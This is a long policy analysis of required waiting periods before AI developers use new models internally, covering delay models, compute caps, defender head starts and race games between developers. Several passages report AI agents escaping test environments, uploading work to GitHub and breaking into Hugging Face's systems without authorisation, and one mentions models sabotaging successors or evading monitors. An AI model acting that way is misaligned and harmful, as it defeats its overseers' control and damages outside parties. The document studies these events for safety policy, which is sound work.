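Häggström, who thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short, supposes that six more generations of Claude models will follow once self-improvement takes off. If all research stopped during each wait, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, and 60-day waits would add almost a year. But research continues during the wait, because staff keep working with the previous model. If that model is nearly as good as the new one, the wait slows them down only a little.

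An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose AI models do all the research, and the amount of research the newest model can do grows at a rate of 2 a year, which multiplies it by about 7.4 each year. Under a wait of L years, researchers have to use the model that was newest L years ago. Once progress settles at a steady rate g, the older model does e^(−gL) times as much research as the newest one, so g must satisfy

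g = c × e^(−gL)

where c is the growth rate without a wait, here 2.

| Wait | Research by the permitted model, compared with the newest | Growth rate per year | Extra time for what would have been a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 2.00 | None |
| 14 days | 93 per cent | 1.86 | 27 days |
| 60 days | 78 per cent | 1.55 | 106 days |
| 90 days | 71 per cent | 1.41 | 152 days |
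| Nine months | 48 per cent | 0.97 | Almost 13 months |

A longer waiting period gains more time, but each added day gains slightly less than the last, because slower progress narrows the gap between the newest model and an older one.

The AI Futures Project's point that a lag matters most when progress is fastest holds here for the percentage increase in development time, but not for the number of days added. If c were 10, a 60-day wait would add 97 days to a tenfold improvement, which would otherwise take 84 days. If c were 0.5, the same wait would add about 133 days to an improvement that would otherwise take 4.6 years.

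The illustration probably overstates the effect today, because people still do much of the research and computing power limits how many ideas they can test. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If an older model reduced research labour by 22 per cent, progress would slow by only 13 per cent.

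### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

Gould and Bostock added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of *takeoff*, the period when AI research speeds itself up. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The illustration gives similar delays of 34 and 132 days for progress that would otherwise take 15 months, but the match depends on the choice of c.

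Lifland used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate how long a waiting period would delay two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

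In the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

Lifland has the wait start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real delay could be shorter.

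The results also depend on how much AI already contributes to research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project estimates when AI will automate coding. The preferred method extrapolates growth in the speed-up that AI already gives software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then brought the forecasts forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

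Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, which also speeds up progress. If so, losing access to the newest model for 60 days slows a developer less than the AI Futures Project expects.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes an extreme version of this view. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and its model of research has only one input, the computing power available for experiments. If computing power grew half as fast, task length would also grow half as fast. Delaying internal use would gain no time in this model, because progress doesn't depend on which AI the researchers use. The paper acknowledges that the single-input assumption is contestable, and METR's estimate is evidence against it.

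Another uncertainty is how quickly AI will acquire good research judgement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves only a sixth as fast at knowing whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. This part of research judgement is hard to teach because nobody can measure the answer directly. In the adapted model, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. With slower progress, a 60-day-old model would be closer in ability to the newest one, so a wait would probably slow research by a smaller percentage.

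### Limiting computing power instead

A government could also limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving its models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year. In their example of a company's accounts, this research uses 64 per cent of computing power, so the cap would leave the research with less than a quarter of its former share. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would immediately slow by about half, even with no loss of research labour.

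The proposed cap is therefore a much stronger measure than a 60-day wait, so comparing them doesn't show whether caps are better than lags in general. A looser cap would gain less time, and a longer lag would gain more. elifland and romeo judged caps to be as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once while a lag has more effect later. They think the choice is close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible. Neither is clearly easier to enforce, since auditors need to know how a company uses its computing power in both cases.

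The AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI can help with safety research. This favours a lag. But if competitors can easily steal a company's models or train their own on its outputs, an earlier delay may be better, because there is less to copy.

Even Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay won't be enough to stop AI from taking control, and they would use the year to set up a more lasting policy. Lifland thinks it would take many years of delay to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a long enough delay would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei seems to think American rules and good choices by companies could be enough.

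They disagree mainly about how much work it will take to make very capable AI safe. If one more year of safety research would be enough, a four-month delay would provide a third of it. If the work takes ten years, four months will make little difference unless governments use the time to arrange a longer delay. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the work will take.

Safety researchers also need computing power, and they could get more of it without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take the extra computing power either from its customers or from research on better models. Taking it from customers early in takeoff reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested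 that also cuts research on better models.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the company exposed for longer to the risks of its existing models. Gan's percentages depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, so they are weak evidence about the actual risk. They do suggest that a waiting period would achieve more if companies also had to spend more on safety.

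### What testers can find before the wait ends

How much testers find during a waiting period depends on the kind of fault as well as the number of days.

Suppose a fault appears in one task in 5,000, and testers give the model 100 tasks a day. They have a 24 per cent chance of seeing the fault in 14 days, 70 per cent in 60 days and 83 per cent in 90 days. At 1,000 tasks a day, they would have a 94 per cent chance in the first 14 days. For rare faults like this, running more tests each day can substitute for a longer wait.

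Running more copies of a model in tests is less useful for finding a fault that takes a long time to develop. If a model goes wrong only after three weeks on the same project, a 14-day test can't show it, however many copies the testers run. A 60-day test could show it and leave more than five weeks to find the cause. Memory is one source of such problems, according to annawang. A model that keeps notes from one task to the next could change gradually as the notes build up. Testers could try to save time by giving it weeks of invented notes, but it might behave differently if it recognised them as fake.

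A 60-day wait also doesn't guarantee that each model gets 60 days' worth of the testing team's work. If a developer produces a new model every 20 days, three models will be in testing at any time, and each will get only about 20 days' worth unless the developer expands the team.

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to a research model the company used only in-house. OpenAI had been testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards, and agents had collaborated and used the internet without authorisation. A waiting rule that allowed only safety testing would still have permitted such a test.

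Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but would add the condition that the public must have been using a model for at least 90 days before its developer can use it to build a successor. Brinton's rule also puts public release first, but it would let a developer release a model and use it for AI research on the same day, which Patel's condition would prevent.

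*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the main argument. Public release is risky because users may get around a model's safeguards, but using the model to build its successor is riskier. A developer that isn't confident enough to release a model should therefore not use it to build the next one.

Public use would also expose the model to far more tasks, and longer projects, than a testing team could arrange. But customers mostly use the model for different work than AI researchers do, so they might never see a fault that appears only when a model prepares training data for its successor. The developer would still need its own tests to find such faults.

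### A head start for defenders

A new model that is good at finding security holes can help both defenders and attackers of software. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of the holes before attackers find them. None of the proposed waits on AI research would require developers to give defenders early access, but a developer could give it to selected defenders during the wait.

Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used this access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

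Landolt and colleagues model the contest week by week. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually over nine weeks. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or study a published patch to see what it repairs. Each week, each step has some chance of succeeding, and a better AI model raises that chance.

By one set of estimates, if both sides have Mythos, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, building the attack takes almost 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes out first. Giving both sides the better model at the same time speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead.

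In this model, the best head start for defenders is 12 weeks for a single flaw and 24 weeks for two. With two flaws and a 24-week head start, attacks are about a fifth less frequent than if everyone gets the AI model at once. A two-week head start is too short to release any patch before attackers get the AI model, because each of the defender's four steps takes at least a week. The chance of releasing a patch for a single flaw in time is about 42 per cent with eight weeks and about 75 per cent with 12.

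A software company can sometimes repair an urgent flaw within days, so the model may be too pessimistic about short head starts. The success rates are also uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues got them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the rates from test results. Some kind of head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of their simulations, but its ideal length depends on how much delay costs the developer, and they had no public data on that. Their work therefore supports letting defenders go first much more strongly than it supports a wait of 168 days.

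Their model also assumes that attackers can't get an equally good AI model from anyone else. Commey drops this assumption. A head start now succeeds only if defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers need just over a year.

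Attackers might be faster. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The last column of the table shows the result if attackers need five and a half months on average. Commey warns that the lag between models is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs, so that column is only an illustration.

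| Head start | Chance of success in Commey's baseline | Chance if attackers need 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 60 days | 31 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 90 days | 42 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 168 days | 58 per cent | 47 per cent |
| No public release | 72 per cent | 53 per cent |

For waits of 14 to 90 days, the defenders' speed matters more than the attackers'. If defenders could finish in half the time, a 60-day head start would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in the baseline, more often than a 90-day head start at their original speed. Commey would therefore make the length of the head start depend on concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of fixing it in advance.

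To benefit much from a head start, approved defenders also need a version of the model that will analyse attacks for them. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards classified the commands as an attack. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own systems.

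The 90 days of public use under Patel's rule can't also serve as a head start for defenders, because the public includes attackers. A developer could give defenders access for 12 weeks before the 90 days of public use, which would postpone AI research with the model by 174 days. Giving defenders 24 weeks would postpone it by 258 days, close to the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggests for different reasons.

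## Whether a required delay makes firms more careful or more hasty

Estimates of the benefits of a waiting period usually assume that developers would finish their models on the same day with or without the rule. If the rule made them declare sooner that their models were finished, the public could get worse models and no extra time. Qi argues that this would happen and calls it the paper's most striking result.

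### How a delay could backfire

The argument uses the race between two developers described earlier, in which the leader takes 70 per cent of the market by releasing at time 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent. Higher-quality models do less harm to the public.

Suppose a regulator makes each developer wait for a period D between announcing that its model is finished and releasing it. The developer may not change the model during the wait, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug while the FDA reviews it. Since D is the same for both developers, whoever announces first also releases first, so they race to announce.

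Qi concludes that developers would announce earlier by exactly the length of the required wait. They would release the model on the same date, but with less development. With a wait of 0.2, they would announce at 0.18, when quality is 17 per cent. If the wait were longer than 0.38, they would announce on the first day and release whatever they had. On this argument, any required delay is worse for society than no rule.

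Qi offers little evidence that this has happened. The main real example is China, where since August 2023 generative AI services have had to pass a filing and security assessment before release. Regulators had approved thousands of filings by October 2025, but Qi has no data on whether the process made the models worse.

### Why the announcement date stays put

Developers would indeed race to announce, but the delay does not make them do it sooner. A developer that announces first, at time a, earns 0.7 × e^(−r(a + D)) × q(a), where r is the discount rate and q(a) is the model's quality at time a. A developer that follows at a later time f earns 0.3 × e^(−r(f + D)) × q(f). The first announcement comes when leading is worth as much as following:

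0.7 × e^(−r(a + D)) × q(a) = 0.3 × e^(−r(f + D)) × q(f)

The factor e^(−rD) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the same condition as in the race without a delay. The developer therefore still announces at 0.38, and releases at 0.38 + D with the same quality as before.

In the appendix, Qi does this division and gets the original condition, which puts the announcement at 0.38, but then gives the date as 0.38 − D. No other assumption in the paper makes this result correct. The appendix also has the follower announce D earlier, but the follower's best date, 2.40, doesn't depend on the delay either. Qi also says the result requires the benefits of being first to begin at the announcement, but D would then drop out of the payoffs altogether, and the date would still be 0.38.

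Qi accepts that the result disappears if developers may keep improving their models during the wait. If an announcement is free and does not freeze the model, a developer facing a wait of 0.2 can announce at 0.18, keep working and release at 0.38, exactly as it would have without the rule. The claim that the release would move to 0.38 + D, with a better model, is therefore also wrong. The table shows what the leading developer does under this wait.

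| Rule | Announces | Releases | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | No announcement needed | 0.38 | 32 per cent |
| Model frozen during the wait, according to Qi | 0.18 | 0.38 | 17 per cent |
| Model frozen during the wait, corrected | 0.38 | 0.58 | 32 per cent |
| Work continues during the wait, according to Qi | 0.38 | 0.58 | 44 per cent |
| Work continues during the wait, corrected | 0.18 or earlier | 0.38 | 32 per cent |

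A short wait has an effect only because of the freeze, which Qi blames for the harm. Without the freeze, both developers would announce on the first day and work until the wait ended. The rule would then set a minimum development time, which would change nothing unless the wait were longer than 0.38.

### When a delay does make firms hurry

The delay cancels out only because it shrinks every payoff in the same proportion, which it no longer does when an outside date matters. Suppose a large customer will choose between the released models at time 1.0. Qi's conclusion is right in this case, because under a wait of 0.2 a developer that wants the contract has to freeze its model at 0.8, when quality is 55 per cent, instead of at 1.0, when it is 63 per cent.

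A model that will soon be out of date is a less extreme case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation of models ends all sales at time 5, and that developers don't otherwise mind waiting for their money. Without a rule, the leader releases at 0.28 and the follower at 1.50. With a required wait of 1, the leader freezes its model at 0.25 and the follower at 1.31. The follower's quality falls from 78 to 73 per cent. Both developers hurry, but the leader finishes its model earlier by only about 3 per cent of the length of the wait, and the follower by about 20 per cent.

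AI models go out of date quickly, so a required wait would probably make developers finish somewhat sooner. If a successor will replace a model on a fixed date, each day of waiting takes a day from the model's useful life, which gives the developer a reason to stop training a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to a wait on internal use. But this objection to required waits is much weaker than the claim that developers would give up a day of development for every day of waiting.

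### Four ways to slow a release

Qi compares the delay with three other policies. Under a minimum standard, nobody may release a model until its quality reaches a set level, here 93 per cent. A tax charges each developer for the harm its model does. A credible voluntary promise binds both developers to the release date that a developer without rivals would choose.

Welfare in this comparison is the value of the models to customers minus the harm to the public, with later amounts discounted. The last column uses the same formula but assumes that one developer leads and the other follows later, as in the corrected race, when no binding date applies. It also keeps the announcement date fixed under the delay.

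| Policy | First release | Welfare according to Qi | Welfare, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Delay of 0.19 with the model frozen | 0.58 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| Tax on harm | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Credible promise | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A delay alone makes almost no difference to welfare, because it postpones benefits and harms by the same amount. If both developers released immature models at 0.38, the delay would raise welfare slightly, from −0.59 to −0.58. With one leader and one follower, it lowers welfare by about 0.001.

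Safety checks during the wait would outweigh that loss if they prevented just 1 per cent of the harm, even with a wait of 0.5, which is longer than the leader's whole development time. Qi accepts that a delay could do more good than harm if it helped to screen out bad models.

The tax helps less than the promise or the standard because a developer that pays for the harm it causes still gains by releasing first. The standard works because no developer may release a model before it passes, and no developer gains by delaying release after that.

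But a low standard can reduce welfare, contrary to Qi's claim that any standard between the quality reached at date 0.38 and the best level improves on having no rule. Suppose the regulator requires a quality of 48 per cent, which both developers reach at 0.65. Half of the market at that date is worth 0.22 to a developer, slightly more than the 0.21 it would get by following at 2.40. The developer that would otherwise have waited therefore releases early too, and welfare falls from 0.06 to −0.06.

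All these figures depend on the assumption that a better model is a safer one and that a perfect model does no harm. This suits a product whose main danger is that it doesn't work properly, but it suits AI research less well, because a more capable model may also be better at sabotage or evading its monitors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the reverse, that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. If they are right, a standard has to measure safety separately from capability, and extra development time won't necessarily help a model meet it.

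### Dates and tests when progress is uncertain

In Qi's example, every model improves at a known speed, so a standard of 93 per cent is the same rule as a minimum development time of 2.64. A regulator could enforce the minimum time instead of testing the models.

Suppose a model may improve at half or one and a half times the expected speed, and nobody knows which in advance. The slow model reaches 93 per cent at time 5.28 and the fast one at 1.76. A minimum time of 2.64 would allow the slow model to be released at 73 per cent and delay the fast one until it reached 98 per cent. By Qi's formula, the slow model would then cause 14 times as much harm as one that met the standard.

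Qi argues that uncertainty makes delays even worse, because a developer must freeze its model before it knows how further work would turn out. This holds if the developer has only one chance to file. In practice, the developer can train a better model while the frozen one waits, file that too, and release whichever it prefers once both waiting periods have ended.

However, someone has to write the test first, and Qi notes that European standards bodies have repeatedly been late in writing the technical standards for the AI Act. Qi also notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may become a delay of unknown length. Developers can also retake tests. If an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits five slightly different versions has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. The rule would need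 to count failed attempts as well as the final pass.

It may be even harder to say when a developer can resume after a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model, built to work for long periods, that got around the restrictions on its test environment and uploaded its work to GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored access weeks later, according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*. The post also describes a long search for published criteria for resuming, which mostly found phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The main exception was protecting model weights from theft, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security. Alaga and Schuett propose a stricter standard for resuming than for stopping, but leave open what would count as adequate for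 each danger.

A calendar rule avoids that argument, but it can let a firm release a bad model on schedule, which a test rule avoids. The European code of practice combines the two in a small way by giving evaluators at least 20 business days, a figure miclchen quotes, for a test whose result still matters.

### Testing first and deciding afterwards

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it.

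They favour this over a tax because developers and regulators may disagree about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system earns its developer 10 but might do harm of 100, for which the developer would have to pay in full. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent and the developer at 5 per cent. The developer expects to gain 5, so it releases the system even though the regulator expects society to lose 10.

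A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, would stop that release. But an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial, because it expects the trial to bring good news. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce their tax. The regulator doesn't need to know developers' beliefs if it sets the size of the trial directly.

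The best size depends on what the trial can teach. Suppose that only full release is certain to reveal the danger, and that a trial with a share m of the population reveals it with probability m^s, where s is between 0 and 1. The best share is then

m = (s × Λ)^(1/(1 − s))

up to a maximum of everyone. Λ is the expected later gain from the information divided by the expected loss from exposing one more person now. If s is one half and society's Λ is 0.4, the trial should include 4 per cent of people and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the danger. A developer that ignored most of the harm might have a Λ of 1 and would choose 25 per cent.

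Guerreiro and colleagues' model differs most from a wait-then-commit rule when a trial is inconclusive. In their model, a system that was too risky to release at the start is still too risky if the trial produces no new information, so the regulator refuses it. Under a wait-then-commit rule, the developer would go ahead.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a trial before wider release, along with more than 50 financial regulators that let firms try out new products on a few customers. Their economic model has only one developer, though, so the developer can't lose its market to a rival by running a trial. They also evaluate the outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so the policy is best only if the regulator is right about the risk. A trial is most useful when the regulator can undo its effects, which may be impossible if an AI model has sabotaged its successor.

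### How developers could game the clock

The corrected version of Qi's model suggests that if a required waiting period for AI research starts before the AI model is final, it can run out during work the developer was going to do anyway. A developer would look for this weakness first.

Suppose training takes 100 days and the wait is 60. If a developer can start the clock with an early checkpoint on day 20, its wait ends on day 80, and it can use the finished model as soon as training ends on day 100. annawang considers starting the clock from the first checkpoint, from the final one, or from any that is "sufficiently similar" to the final model. The last option would lead to disputes over every change. annawang prefers to tie the clock to a fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer could not use the finished model until day 160. This brings back the freeze, but only for the filed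 version, so the developer doesn't have to abandon improvements as it does in Qi's model.

A drawback of a required delay is that small repairs have to wait too, unless the rule uses the looser test from elifland and romeo, which is based on capability instead of age. That test would require a reliable way to measure capability.

Measurement matters even more if the rule covers only large gains. annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting one large jump into a series of small ones. But with a threshold of 10 points, a developer could immediately use a model that was 9 points better. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag has no threshold, so developers would gain nothing by splitting a jump.

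Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold. For its broader proposals, the AI Futures Project recommends a combined measure of capability that includes some private tests, which developers can't prepare for. It also recommends having outside evaluators who can test internal models. A waiting rule with a threshold would need the same protections.

A developer may also treat the end of the wait as permission to go ahead, whatever the tests have found so far. Anthropic's 14-day wait allows this because it ends without any further decision. The remedy is to allow use only after the minimum time has passed and an evaluator has confirmed that the tests are complete and the results acceptable.

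Anthropic's delay to its next training run comes closer to this design, because it has a minimum length and continues if safety progress is unsatisfactory. But Anthropic judges that progress itself, while investors press it to keep up with its rivals, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. An outside evaluator would be more independent, but would need to be able to withhold approval without having to prove its case by a set date. Otherwise it would face the same deadline pressure as the FDA's reviewers.

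## Whether competing AI developers would keep to a shared wait

A developer that waits 60 days before using its new model has to believe that its rivals are waiting too. In Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

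In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why rivals might keep racing even if all of them would rather stop. They model a race that can end in disaster for everyone. Fudenberg also helped build the preemption model behind Qi's model of a race between AI developers.

### How far two developers go before they stop

Two firms improve a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' income. The chance of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears only when both firms have stopped. A firm that stops alone therefore falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster.

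Each firm compares the percentage by which further development raises its income with the chance of disaster in the same period. The two are comparable because better technology raises all future income and a disaster destroys all of it. If its rival is frozen at level c, a firm at level t gains by continuing as long as

∂ log π(t, c)/∂t > λ(t)

where π is the firm's income and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes.

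If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, this comparison sets a lower and an upper bound on how far the technology goes. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started (c = 0). The upper bound is where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and would never advance again (c = t). That assumption is optimistic for a firm in a race, so if going further isn't worth the danger even then, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too. Either firm can therefore stop at the upper bound knowing that the other will follow.

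The technology always reaches the lower bound, because the last firm still developing has at least as much to gain as a firm without a rival. This assumes that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how much rivalry can matter even when nothing is hidden. The income available to a firm grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology improves, and the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market equally, both bounds are at time 1.01, and their formulas give a 22 per cent chance of a disaster by then. If better technology also wins a larger share of the market, the bounds move to 1.91 and 3.47, and the chance of a disaster rises to 44 per cent by the lower bound and 78 per cent by the upper.

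The analysis so far assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the danger persists after both firms stop. Because stopping no longer removes the existing danger, a firm stops only if further development would make the danger grow fast enough. If the danger stays constant, the firm never stops. This version may suit AI better if developers keep using a hazardous model while they delay the next one.

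### When a stop is hard to see

If one firm stops and its rival learns of this only after a random delay, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses income and both firms remain in danger.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing leads to disaster after one year on average, if the unit of time is a year. Development raises a firm's own income at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of its current income if both stop immediately, but only 1.2 years if both race until disaster. The table shows what a firm gets if only one stops at first.

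| Average time to notice a stop | Value to the firm that stops first | Value to the firm that stops when it notices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Stopping second is always better than stopping first, so each firm waits for the other to stop, as the owners of neighbouring oil tracts did. If firms notice a stop quickly enough, they eventually stop, but they overshoot the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to how long they take to notice.

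If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, although there are still others in which both stop. The limit is so long because disaster is so close in this example that a firm has little to lose by stopping first, even if its rival will probably notice too late.

A developer that thinks the risk of disaster is small compared with the profit from further progress would prefer to continue regardless of what its rival does, and better monitoring wouldn't change that. Whether shared restraint is possible therefore depends partly on how dangerous developers think the next model is.

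### How much trust a joint stop needs

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose the rival might be a firm that never stops. They define trust as the chance that the rival is willing to stop if the other firm does. With the same numbers as before, their formulas give these results.

| Average time to notice a stop | Both firms always race | Both stopping and racing are possible | Endless racing becomes unlikely between two willing firms |
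|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Trust below 6.9 per cent | 6.9 to 30.1 per cent | Above 30.1 per cent |
| 2 years | Below 8.7 per cent | 8.7 to 17.4 per cent | Above 17.4 per cent |
| 1 year | Below 11.1 per cent | Never | Above 11.1 per cent |
| 6 months | Below 7.9 per cent | Never | Above 7.9 per cent |
| None | Below 4.7 per cent | Never | Above 4.7 per cent |

Suppose two firms each think there is a one-in-twelve chance (8.3 per cent) that the other is willing to stop. They can stop together if noticing takes four years. They always race if it takes two years or one, but stopping becomes possible again if it takes six months.

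Faster detection has this odd effect because firms can either stop together on an agreed date or stop one after the other. When detection is quick, a firm loses little by continuing past the agreed date to check whether its rival has really stopped. If both firms do this, the agreement fails. But quick detection also makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. As detection improves, the agreed date stops working before stopping first becomes worthwhile, so there is a range of detection speeds at which neither works.

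The required trust is low, at 8 per cent, because the danger in the example is extreme. If disaster came after 22 months of racing instead of 12, the required trust with a six-month detection lag would rise to about 23 per cent.

Trust between willing firms also doesn't protect them from an unwilling one. If each of two firms has a 10 per cent chance of being one that never stops, the chance that at least one of them never stops is 19 per cent. In this model, disaster then follows whatever the other firm does.

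### A wait that ends on a known date

Fudenberg and Koh leave the possibility of restarting to future work, so applying their results to a 60-day wait takes some inference. Being the only developer to wait is much less risky than being the only one to stop permanently, because the developer resumes after 60 days and falls only somewhat behind. The benefit is also smaller, since the danger returns when the wait ends.

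Monitoring would also differ from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm looks for proof that its rival has stopped, and finding none suggests that the race continues. Under a waiting rule, evaluators look for proof that a developer has broken the rule, so finding none is mildly reassuring, though they could have missed a violation.

The biggest difference is probably that developers would face the same choice with every new model, so they could punish a breach by refusing to wait the next time. In the earlier example, two firms earn 3 each if both wait and 2 each if both hurry, while a firm that hurries alone earns 4. If a breach becomes known before the next wait, each firm does better by waiting as long as each round matters to it at least half as much as the one before. If a breach stays hidden for three rounds, which is six months with 60-day waits, each round has to matter at least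 79 per cent as much as the one before.

This threat weakens if developers expect the race to end soon. A developer that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear what rivals will do in the following round. A voluntary wait would therefore be least reliable late in takeoff, when the AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable. A legal penalty doesn't have this weakness if the government can still enforce it.

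### What developers have done so far

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment that was close to a promise to stop first. Anthropic would have paused regardless of what its rivals did, for as long as its safety measures lagged. Kaplan came to see this as pointless while competitors pressed ahead. The replacement policy still calls for delay when Anthropic can't show that it has contained a catastrophic risk, but only while it still has a lead over its rivals.

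In November, Anthropic nevertheless began its 14-day wait without asking rivals to do the same. The two decisions are compatible, because a pause of unknown length could put a developer behind its rivals, while a 14-day wait would set it back only slightly. The 14-day wait is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept 60 days alone. It intends to adopt the longer wait only if its competitors have to do the same.

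Amodei thinks a company acting alone can change what its rivals do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This may work for practices that take little effort or attract good staff. Competitors have less reason to copy a wait that slows research, and it is too early to know whether any will.

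OpenAI has paused work without any fixed rule. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described at least a partial halt to deal with misalignment. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training a second time.

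OpenAI and Anthropic have also built internal tools that automatically stop a model's work under certain conditions. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI tool that alerts safety staff to worrying behaviour by a model and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic has a tool that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

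These cases count against the simplest race models, in which nobody ever holds back alone. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, since an escaped agent can damage the company as well as outsiders. Both of its halts also followed an escape, so they are weak evidence that a developer would wait when nothing has visibly gone wrong, as a fixed waiting period requires.

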